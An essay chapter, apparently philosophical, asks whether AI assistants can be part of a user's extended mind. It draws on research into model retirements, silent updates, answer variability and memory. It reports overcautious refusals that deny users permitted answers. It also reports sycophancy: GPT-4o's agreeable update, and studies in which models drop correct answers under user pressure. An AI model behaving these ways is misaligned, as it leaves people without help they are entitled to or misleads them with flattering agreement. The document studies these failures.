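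Uptime figures do not account for usage limits. Some customers rarely reach these limits, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* promises business subscribers unlimited messages with one model, GPT-5.5 Instant. Other users get a substitute model when they reach their limit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an arrangement from March 2026 in which paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking continued with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select by name. OpenAI had set up a similar fallback for free users in 2025. The provider thus keeps the service available by changing the model, so after reaching her limit Ruth might have a different assistant from the one that had been helping her.

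Long conversations bring other limits. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) point out in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that a conversational system reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn, so a long exchange uses up more of a user's allowance. Providers advise people to start a new conversation when the current one grows long or slow. Near the maximum length, the provider either closes the conversation or replaces its earlier part with a summary. These limits hardly affect a question about trains, but they matter more for Ruth's budget. Each step there builds on earlier ones, which gives her the strongest case for saying that the exchange is part of her thinking.

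### Refusals as failures of access

An assistant can be running normally and still decline to answer. OpenAI (2026) said in January that it was working on unnecessary refusals and overly cautious responses, and in March it said an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends". If Ruth asks whether she can drink wine with her prescribed painkiller and the assistant only tells her to see a doctor, she doesn't get an answer, even though the provider will record the service as up.

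Refusals differ from outages because they depend on the subject. Ruth's assistant might answer every question about trains but avoid most questions about medicines. As with the waiter who knows only a customer's favorite dishes, refusals on one subject need not disqualify the assistant on another. Otto can read any entry in his notebook, so Ruth's case is closer to that of Lucy, the woman with slow memory, in the version where she needs a psychotherapist's help to recall an address. If Ruth has to reword a question four times to get her answer, the assistant has the information, but she cannot get it easily.

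A predictable refusal does less damage than an erratic one. If the assistant never discusses doses, Ruth will learn to rely on a pharmacist instead. But if it answers on Monday and refuses on Thursday, she may not find out that it can refuse until she needs the answer.

### Changes under the same name

Dependable access helps Ruth less if the assistant behaves differently from the one she came to rely on. A provider can use the same name, such as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-5.5 Instant", for successive versions of a model. According to its release notes, OpenAI changed three models in 2026 without renaming them. It made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone" in February, changed how GPT-5.3 Instant used web results and phrased its answers in two March updates, and made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers easier to read in May.

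A provider can also change an assistant without changing the model's parameters. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational by editing the model's standing instructions. OpenAI also adjusts how long its reasoning models work on a problem before answering. On January 10, it shortened that time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster responses, and accidentally shortened it for a third setting, Extended. It didn't restore Extended until February 4, so for 25 days people who chose that setting got less reasoning than before under the same name.

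Automatic routing makes a product's name even less informative. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it replaced ChatGPT's menu of models with a system that selects one for each request. Willison, who writes a weblog about language models, says the old menu had confused people and many had stayed with the default. They no longer had to choose, but two of Ruth's messages in a row could now go to different models. OpenAI says users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT, and Platformer welcomed a plan to display it. The model also changed for some people who hadn't opened ChatGPT. 9to5Mac reports that requests sent to ChatGPT through Apple's Siri and writing tools moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with the iOS 26 generation of Apple's software.

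Developers can avoid some of these changes by pinning a model. Through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use a model directly, they can request a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and keep getting it after the default changes. A pinned model can still answer the same question in different ways. People using an ordinary app generally cannot pin a version, and pinned versions also expire. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that a single shutoff date covered 17 model identifiers, including dated versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and versions that customers had trained further on their own data.

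Replacements now come quickly. According to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Sol 49 days later, on November 17.

### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

The best-documented case of such changes is GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu (2026) reconstructs its history in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, and the table combines that account with OpenAI's notices.

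| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o. |
| April 25, 2025 | OpenAI updates the model under the same name. |
| April 29, 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the update because the answers are overly agreeable. |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and most ChatGPT users lose access to GPT-4o. |
| Later in August 2025 | OpenAI restores GPT-4o as an option after protests. |
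| September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that it may switch sensitive conversations to another model, whichever one the user selected. |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces the model's retirement from ChatGPT. |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires it there, 641 days after its release. |

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had announced better problem-solving in science and mathematics and better timing in saving memories, so users who read the announcement had no particular reason to expect flattery. This affects the trust that Clark's conditions require, because anyone who accepted the assistant's answers as automatically as before during those four days was relying on a model that agreed more readily.

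The name GPT-4o covered several model versions. In March 2025, OpenAI said that the version then running in ChatGPT was available to developers as "chatgpt-4o-latest", and that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. It removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026, and when Wu wrote in August, the newest dated version of GPT-4o was still the one from November 2024. Developers therefore could not request a dated version of the model that people had talked to in the summer of 2025.

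The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 led to a protest on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of that month. About 13 percent expressed practical dependence, for instance on how GPT-4o fitted into a person's work, and about 27 percent expressed attachment to it as a companion. One user called it a partner in a creative business and described its removal without notice as a huge blow. Many objected to having no say. Among posts that used words such as "forced", 52 percent appealed to users' rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts, although only 31 posts used such language.

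Wu's larger collection contains 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 28 percent the lack of an equivalent alternative, and 11 percent personal support or a shared working history. Most demands went beyond getting the model back. The most common demand, made in 46 percent of the posts that demanded anything, was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, and has so far checked the sorting of reasons on a sample of only 200 posts.

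Neither study can show how many users felt this way, because Lai's 381 accounts and Wu's 6,270 all belonged to people who chose to post under a protest hashtag. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but Bye and Kuhlmann put the number affected at about 800,000. The 0.1 percent figure is weak evidence of how many would have chosen GPT-4o if it had remained the default.

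The posts are also weaker evidence of extended minds than their intensity suggests, because none of the trust-and-glue conditions requires affection. Someone who mourns GPT-4o as a friend could still meet the conditions, since Clark and Chalmers allow that even another person might hold some of one's beliefs, but their grief is not evidence that they do. The users most like Otto, who relies on his notebook, are those who had built their work around the model and could no longer do it in the same way.

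*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tests the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold and robotic by assessing psychological safety across generations of OpenAI's models. It notes that no published study had previously measured the claims behind the protest, and it concludes, as its title indicates, that empathy was not what changed. But a model can do as well as its predecessor on such an assessment and still disrupt a user's routine, because the user has learned how to phrase requests for the old model and which of its answers to doubt.

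### Present retirement arrangements

Users made the same complaints in late 2026. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users called the model's coming retirement painful and considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

OpenAI has given ChatGPT users different amounts of notice before retiring models. It announced GPT-4o's final retirement 15 days ahead. In May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, a reasoning model. When it retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on their successors. Business and education customers get more time. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could use GPT-4o inside their own customized assistants until April 3, 2026. OpenAI also offers them some older models for "a limited transition period", according to its *Legacy Model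 Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

Developers also receive notice so that they can test a replacement before the old model stops working. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, some may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated computing capacity. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's shutdown date is January 14, 2027. An individual subscriber like Ruth receives a warning and a successor model, but she cannot keep the model she has.

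### A model, a product or a conversation

Whether Ruth still has the same assistant after a replacement depends on what she is coupled to. Chalmers holds that people talk to something bound to a conversation thread. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that he reaches this view by ruling out other candidates. He rules out the model because it is an abstract mathematical function that doesn't change during a conversation, and because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it. He rules out the hardware because a provider may compute one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine serves many conversations at once.

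A virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever machines, is more promising. But if routing brings another model into the conversation, one instance ends and another begins, and the user would be talking to two individuals without noticing. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world implement the cart, but the shopper still deals with one real, though virtual, cart.

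Other philosophers disagree about how closely the parts of a thread are connected. Jonathan Birch argues that too little connects one step of the computation to the next, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) defends the opposing view that a character can have a continuous mental life even if several models help to produce it. Beckmann and Butlin also reject Birch's view, but for reasons that count against the thread. While a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model at least 20 times smaller than the leading ones, the step at token 101 draws on 64,000 such connections (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens). These connections carry far more information than the written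 transcript. A different model cannot simply reuse the stored results and has to process the transcript again. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favor the virtual instance, even though this means that a conversation can involve more than one individual.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the search for the model's physical location interesting but thinks it reaches a dead end. The search may not matter much for the extended mind thesis. These philosophers want to know whom or what a user is talking to, whereas Clark and Chalmers's original argument depends on what guides the user's thought and action. What guides Ruth's may differ each time she uses the assistant.

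When Ruth checks a train, she relies on the product. She opens the same app and trusts what it tells her, so if a new model gives the same correct departure time, nothing she depends on has changed. In her budget session, she relies on the thread, which holds the figures she has already settled. Switching models halfway through might do little harm if the new one works sensibly from the same figures. Some users of GPT-4o would say they relied on the model itself. For one of them, neither the app, which was still available, nor the conversation could replace it. That user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

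The deposit is the hardest case because it involves a standing belief. Suppose the assistant would have told Ruth on Monday that her landlord may deduct the cost of repainting, but would tell her the opposite after an update on Tuesday. If its answers are her beliefs, she changed her mind overnight without learning, forgetting or considering anything. Clark and Chalmers raise a similar puzzle about whether Otto believes information that somebody else has newly put in his notebook, and they decline to give a categorical answer. Otto's puzzle involves unusual tampering, but Ruth's would arise with any update that changed the answer.

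Requiring an assistant to stay exactly the same would be too strict, since Inga's brain also changes from year to year. Otto could keep all his beliefs if he copied his notebook correctly into a new one. The replacement has to preserve whatever the person relies on. Wu similarly distinguishes technical succession, in which a newer version takes an older one's place, from effective replacement, in which users can carry on what they were doing. A new version of an assistant can meet this condition for someone checking train times but not for a novelist who depended on a particular style of suggestion.

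### Maintainability

After these changes, an assistant that met Clark's conditions when Ruth began using it may no longer meet them. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a fourth trust-and-glue condition. The person must continually evaluate whether the outside resource is still reliable, trustworthy and accessible, and must be able to remove it from the system as soon as it fails. The human has to remain in charge, and the AI needs a switch-off mechanism from the start. Oliveira advises people not to form such systems with AI at all until they understand it better.

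Oliveira's main worry is that an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with its user's and gradually take control of their joint decisions. Oliveira's proposed condition also applies to a more ordinary danger, that the provider changes the system and the user carries on as before. Clark's conditions already imply part of it, since they require a resource to be reliably available. Oliveira grants this overlap but thinks the condition is worth making explicit.

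Evaluating the assistant conflicts with automatic endorsement, however. If a user evaluated it all the time, it would no longer be part of her mind, just as Otto's notebook is no longer part of his when he grows suspicious of it. One way to meet both demands is for Ruth to accept the assistant's answers from day to day but test it every few weeks, or after an update, with questions she can check. People similarly don't question each thing they see, but they visit an optician when road signs begin to blur.

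Even this milder condition is hard for Ruth to meet, because she has to know when to look. She could read the provider's notes, but most people don't, and the notes can come late. OpenAI accidentally cut thinking time starting on January 10, and its published account is dated February 4. Parity is also a reason not to make the condition strict. Inga doesn't continually evaluate her memory, and someone whose memory is failing may be the last to notice. If a resource had to be continually evaluated to belong to a mind, much of biological memory would not qualify. Maintainability is easier to defend as advice about which resources to rely on than as a condition on what a mind contains.

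Ruth also lacks full control over her assistant. She can stop using it whenever she likes, which gives her the kind of switch Oliveira wants, but only the provider can keep it unchanged.

### Whether withdrawal interferes with thinking

If an assistant can be part of how a person thinks, withdrawing it may interfere with that person's thinking. Bye and Kuhlmann base this argument on cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own thinking without interference, which others developed in response to drugs, brain technology and surveillance. They argue that a provider needs a justification for disrupting an environment in which someone is actively reasoning, and that the justification must be proportionate to what the disruption cuts off. They apply this to retiring an assistant and to smaller interventions, such as rerouting a sensitive message or closing a long conversation. In their view,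 the provider must tell users what it is doing to their thinking, why, and how they can consent or object.

Bye and Kuhlmann say their argument holds even if the assistant is not part of anyone's mind and only supports a person's thinking from outside, as embedded cognition holds. This protects the argument from the coupling-constitution objection but also makes it less distinctive. A town that closes its library also disrupts people's reasoning, and most of us would expect it to give reasons and notice, but would not call the closure an intervention in people's minds.

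A provider can reply that a supplier is entitled to change its tools. Otto owns his notebook, and it continues to exist without anyone maintaining it. Ruth's assistant exists only while a company runs it, so a right to keep it would be a right to other people's work and computers. A friend who has done Ruth's accounts for years is free to stop, even if Ruth can't manage them alone. OpenAI defended retiring GPT-4o partly on such practical grounds, saying it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. It also said it had already improved its newer models in response to feedback from GPT-4o users.

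Some changes also protect users. A rule against altering an assistant that people rely on would have kept the sycophantic update of April 2025 in place. Bye and Kuhlmann's standard correctly allows its reversal, because the justification was strong and people had had only four days to come to depend on the update. The removal of GPT-4o that August is harder to defend by the same standard, since many people had used it for more than a year, and OpenAI acknowledged afterward that some of them needed more time to move their work. A supplier can therefore have the right to change a tool and still have duties about how to do it, including giving reasonable notice and a way for people to take their work with them.

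The extended mind thesis would make the complaint stronger. If the assistant were part of Ruth's mind, removing it would injure her, not just upset her arrangements, and saving money would be a poor excuse, as it would be for removing some of Inga's memories. But the stronger complaint holds only if the assistant was reliable enough to count as part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers say that the mere possibility that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain does not deprive her of a belief. But surgeons almost never do this, whereas OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant twice in March 2026.

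## Different answers to the same question

Ruth could ask the same question twice and get two different answers, even if the provider never updated its model again. The variation comes partly from how the system picks words and partly from how the provider's computers handle many requests at once. Ruth adds more because she rarely words a question the same way twice and sometimes objects to what she reads. For the extended mind thesis, the important differences are those that would change what she thinks or does.

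### How one model version gives several answers

The probabilities that a model assigns to the possible next tokens come from scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is the probability of picking it, and exp is the exponential function. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose Ruth asks whether her landlord may deduct the cost of repainting, the answer so far reads "Your landlord", and only three words can come next.

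| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| may | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| cannot | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely word, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) report in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* that the temperature is 1 by default in OpenAI's and Google's developer interfaces and is also set to 1 in most public chat products. At that temperature, Ruth's answer would continue with "cannot" about one time in 11.

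Of the three words, "can" and "may" give the same advice, while "cannot" gives the opposite. At a temperature of 1, two separate answers would use the same word 51 percent of the time but give the same advice 84 percent of the time. Counting differing texts therefore exaggerates how often an assistant changes its advice. But a single word can also change much of the answer, because an answer that begins with "cannot" will usually go on to justify it.

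At a temperature of zero, the system always takes the highest-scoring token, which should produce the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why it usually doesn't. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A provider's server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one scores higher. Ruth's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

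Thinking Machines gave one of Alibaba's Qwen models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This differs only in wording, since Queens is part of the city. When the company fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the system was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of work that normally took 26 seconds took 42. So a provider could make answers repeatable, but only for identical input. Ruth would still get different answers if she reworded her question or the application supplied different web pages.

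### How often repeated answers agree

Some recent models are very consistent on factual questions. Dalla Pria and colleagues put 15 questions about bird flu to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, asking each question 30 times. One question was whether thoroughly cooked meat from infected poultry is safe to eat. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the answers covered the same topics, but weaker evidence that they gave the same advice. Unrelated lists would still score 0.5, and two long answers could score high while disagreeing in the one sentence about whether the meat is safe.

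True-or-false questions show changes in content more clearly. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true, and compared its answers with the published findings.

| Verdicts over ten identical prompts | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Mixed | 19.8% | 13.2% |
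| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |

In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Cicek recalls several hypotheses whose verdicts split five to five. The researchers stress that more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong verdict in 2025, but about half of those got the same wrong verdict every time, which is an error rather than an inconsistency. The newer model gave fewer mixed verdicts, but its share of errors that never varied was the same.

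Answers vary more when a question calls for judgment. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight models on international crises, running each prompt five times on each model. All five choices matched in 43 percent of cases, from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. In 11 percent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in one run and no escalation in another.

Models also differ a great deal in how consistently they answer on the same task. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), researchers had models answer two survey questions as particular respondents would, ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement among the repeated answers and 0 is chance level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or higher on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60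 on one and 0.77 on the other.

Most of these experiments used developer interfaces, but Ruth uses an app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both kinds of interface, five times each. On average, agreement between runs was 2.1 percentage points lower in the apps. Their measure is lenient because it generally counts two wrong answers as agreeing, even if they differ. They turned off memory and, where they could, web search. Ruth leaves both on, so her answers have more ways to differ.

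Longer tasks give small differences more chances to grow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero except for reasoning models, which don't offer the setting. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36 and one that always fails scores 1, the maximum. Accuracy rose much more than consistency over the period of about 24 months in which the models were released. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

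### Rewording the question

Ruth might ask one day whether her landlord can charge for repainting, and another day whether she has to pay for it. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much rewording adds to the ordinary variation in answers by comparing answers to identical prompts with answers to reworded but equivalent ones. The task was spatial reasoning about which things are in front of or behind others.

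| Model | Agreement on identical prompts | Agreement on equivalent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8% | 57.3% |

Rewording lowered agreement for all six models, by between 6 and 11 percentage points.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 older models on paraphrases screened to make sure that each asked for exactly the same information. To try to remove chance, it had the models always choose the most likely token. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the 13 on several of the tests, still got different grades under different wordings for 30 percent of a set of hard factual questions, 21 percent of questions that invite common misconceptions, 15 percent of school math problems and 8 percent of harder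 math problems. These figures count only changes in grade, so they leave out switches from one wrong answer to another. The factual questions were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so their figure includes cases in which the model answered one wording and declined another.

Most of this variation did not show up in average accuracy. GPT-4o's score on the misconception questions was almost the same whether Faghih and colleagues graded its answers to the original wordings or its most common answers across paraphrases. The two grades differed for 16 percent of the questions, but gains on some canceled losses on others. An earlier study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), found that models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70 to 85 percent of questions. Rabanser and colleagues report modest improvement in the latest models,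 though many still do worse when a customer's request is reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

Faghih and colleagues also found that models often answered at least one paraphrase correctly after getting the original wording wrong. In such cases, the model can produce the right answer, but only if the user happens to choose wording that works. Sensitivity to wording is therefore a problem for access as well as for stability, as it was with refusals.

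A model's answer can also depend on the form of the question. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) had 29 models recommend help for people in mental-health cases and, separately, rate individual options for the same cases. Depending on the model, between 3 and 14 percent of its recommendations were options that it rated below zero. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate, because it recommended a wide range of options but gave relatively low ratings. A caregiver who asked such a model what to do might get a suggestion that the model would rate as a bad idea if asked about it directly.

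### Objecting to the answer

Ruth argues with her assistant about her sister, and her objections can reverse its answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, FlipFlop, in which merely asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

A reversal can also be an improvement if the first answer was wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated reversals that were improvements from those that were not in about 760,000 trials with 11 recent models. They showed a model an earlier answer, usually its own, added one line from a user, and asked it to answer again. They then subtracted the rate at which the model changed its answer without the added line from the rate with it.

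On 240 short moral cases, the models that changed their answers in response to a contrary opinion were not generally the ones that did so in response to a challenge that proposed no verdict. When the user said they were fairly confident of the opposite verdict, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than it did without that statement. A mild challenge that proposed no verdict added only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed increases of 13 points with the contrary opinion and 22 with the mild challenge. Claude Opus 5 kept to its answers in both situations.

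A model that gave the same answer in repeated trials could still change it after an objection. In all 21 initial answers, Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it, but it changed its verdict to "wrong" after one line of disagreement. But pressure had much larger effects on cases where a model's answers were already divided.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a reversal was a correction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the calculation after an objection and gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing new work. When a user stated the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

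This second pattern is a serious problem for the notebook comparison. The entries in Otto's notebook don't change when he doubts them. If Ruth suspects that her landlord is cheating her and the assistant changes its answer to match, she may take its agreement as support when it is only repeating her opinion.

### What Ruth believed before she asked

Suppose we sort the assistant's possible answers to Ruth's question about repainting by content alone. There is a 0.90 probability that it tells her the landlord may charge her, a 0.07 probability that it says he may not, and a 0.03 probability that it says the answer depends on how long she has lived there. If she asks in two separate threads, the probability that the answers agree is 0.90² + 0.07² + 0.03², or about 82 percent. If she asks in five, the probability that every answer says the landlord may charge her is 0.90⁵, or about 59 percent.

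These figures assume that each answer is independent. But within one conversation, the first answer is in the context window when the model produces the second. On the moral cases, Huang and Zhang found that models asked again without an objection changed their answers much less often than they would have if the answers were independent. So Ruth could ask twice in one conversation, get the same answer both times, and still have little idea how much the answers vary.

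One could say that Ruth believed all along that the landlord may charge her, since she would usually have concluded this. Human dispositions have exceptions too. A man who knows his colleague's name may sometimes call her by the wrong one, and we treat this as a slip. But when Ruth gets one of the less likely answers, she might refuse to pay, completely convinced that she is right, and it would not seem to her like a slip.

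The 0.90 is the probability that Ruth will come to hold a certain opinion, not a measure of how strongly she will hold it. A person who is 90 percent confident has some doubt, and may set the money aside in case she is wrong. If Ruth accepts answers automatically, she has no doubt, whichever answer she gets, so it would be inaccurate to say that she was 90 percent confident.

The remaining possibility is that Ruth had no standing belief about repainting and formed one when she read the answer. This description is clearly right if two opposite answers are equally likely, because then nothing in the assistant could explain in advance what she will do. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.90, the first description is still defensible, provided that the same answer stays in the lead when the question is reworded in ordinary ways. The first description is quite natural for a train time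 that the assistant looks up in a timetable and nearly always reports correctly. Whether Ruth has extended beliefs may therefore depend on the question.

### Whether human memory is any steadier

A defender of the extended mind thesis can reply that human memory varies too, as Clark grants. Psychologists generally think people recall an event by reconstructing it from fragments, general knowledge and current cues, and nobody concludes from this that Inga has no beliefs. But the parity principle requires variation in an assistant's answers to play a similar role to variation in memory. Whether it does depends on whether the errors are correlated and whether people notice and correct them.

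Memory and assistants can both repeat an error. Someone who has the wrong street in mind today will probably have it in mind tomorrow. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for the equivalent in a language model, a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning across 15 random samples and when the model always picks the most likely next token. ChatGPT made similar errors on the 13.9 percent of hypotheses that it got wrong all ten times. Many of these errors probably have a common cause, which is ChatGPT's strong tendency to answer "true". In 2025 it correctly rejected only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that the research had not supported.

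Two people who use the same assistant are more likely to make the same mistake than two people who rely on memory. If Inga misremembers where the museum is, her friend probably remembers correctly and can correct her. If Ruth and her friend ask the same model version about repainting, both will get any stable error, so their agreement is very little evidence that the answer is right. People share misconceptions too, but a popular model can give the same error to millions of people.

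Errors that vary should be easier to notice. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found in 8,000 runs that agents were more often wrong on tasks where their actions varied more between runs, although on the hardest tasks the result depended on how the researchers scored the answers. Variation could therefore warn Ruth of a likely mistake, but only if she asks more than once, because one fluent answer doesn't show her the others she might have received. Cicek and colleagues advise managers to repeat their questions. Inga sometimes gets a warning without trying, because she hesitates or remembers giving a different address last week.

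The two cases differ most in how errors are corrected. If Inga walks to the wrong street and finds no museum there, she will probably remember the right one next time. Otto can cross out the entry. Ruth can tell her assistant that it was wrong, but the correction is lost in a new thread unless the application saves it. Some models would also accept her correction if it were mistaken.

The appeal to human memory is therefore weaker when the user cannot see how an assistant's answers vary and its errors return after she corrects them. But people also fail to notice many changes in their own recollections, so a fair comparison would ask people and assistants the same questions at the same intervals.

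### Cited sources and saved answers

Ruth could ask her assistant to cite a source. A government page about deposits gives the same rules every time she opens it, but the assistant has to find that page each time she asks. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested this with medical questions by counting how many of the studies each assistant cited were included in Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. To compare two answers to the same question, the researchers divided the number of included studies cited in both answers by the number cited in at least one. The average was 0.80 for ChatGPT 5.5, 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 0.56, two answers that each cited seven included studies would share about five.

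These figures don't measure changes in content, since two answers can cite different studies and still give the same advice. They do show that an assistant asked for sources may not cite the same ones each time. Ruth gets full stability only if she saves the link and returns to the page herself, in which case she is relying on the page rather than the assistant.

She could also copy the answer into a note. The note won't change with the server's load or the wording of her next question, and she will have consciously accepted its contents, as Otto did with his entries. But it will preserve whichever answer she happened to get, and in the repainting example there is a 10 percent chance that this is one of the less likely answers. If she asked in three separate threads and saved an answer only if it came up at least twice, the probability of saving the leading answer would rise to about 97 percent.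 The leading answer might still be wrong, as Twin Otto's entry was, and the note won't change if the law does. With those reservations, her belief about the deposit would be about as good a candidate for an extended belief as Otto's belief about the museum, but it would be stored in the note, which the assistant only helped her write.

Ruth needs such precautions less when she works on her budget. If she is looking for ways to save money, a second answer that differs from the first may give her a new idea. Rabanser and colleagues allow that consistency in how a system approaches a task may be less desirable in open-ended creative work. She does need the figures she has already settled to stay the same, and the model can usually read them if she stays in the same thread.

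## Memory across sessions

Ruth's settled figures stay available only while she works in the thread that contains them, because a language model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from a conversation after it produces an answer. Within a thread, the application resends the earlier messages to the model each time she writes a new one. When she opens a new thread, the application no longer sends the old messages. If the assistant still seems to remember something from last month, the application has stored it, selected it and put it back into the context window.

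Training is only a partial exception. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. A later model version could therefore learn something Ruth wrote, but she could not rely on it to reproduce a particular address.

Otto is a better test case than Ruth because he cannot fill the gaps from his own memory. Suppose he replaces his paper notebook with an assistant. In March he tells it that his friend Nora lives at 18 Mill Road, and in June he opens a new thread and asks where she lives. If he believed in April and May that she lived there, the address must have been stored where it could guide him when he needed it.

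### Saved facts, summaries, searches and files

At the end of 2026, providers use four main designs, and most products combine several. The oldest is a list of saved facts. OpenAI gave ChatGPT one in April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and usually only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. Google's assistant, Gemini, has a similar feature. Users can type what they want Gemini to remember into a settings page or ask for it in a chat, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

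In the second design, the application writes summaries of past chats. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming" that reviews old conversations and writes notes without being asked. In June 2026, it began introducing a stronger version that can work without the saved list, although some users can still switch back. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Its older system summarized a user's chats every 24 hours, but according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, its assistant Claude now saves separate topics during the conversation. If Ruth mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date is available in her next conversation.

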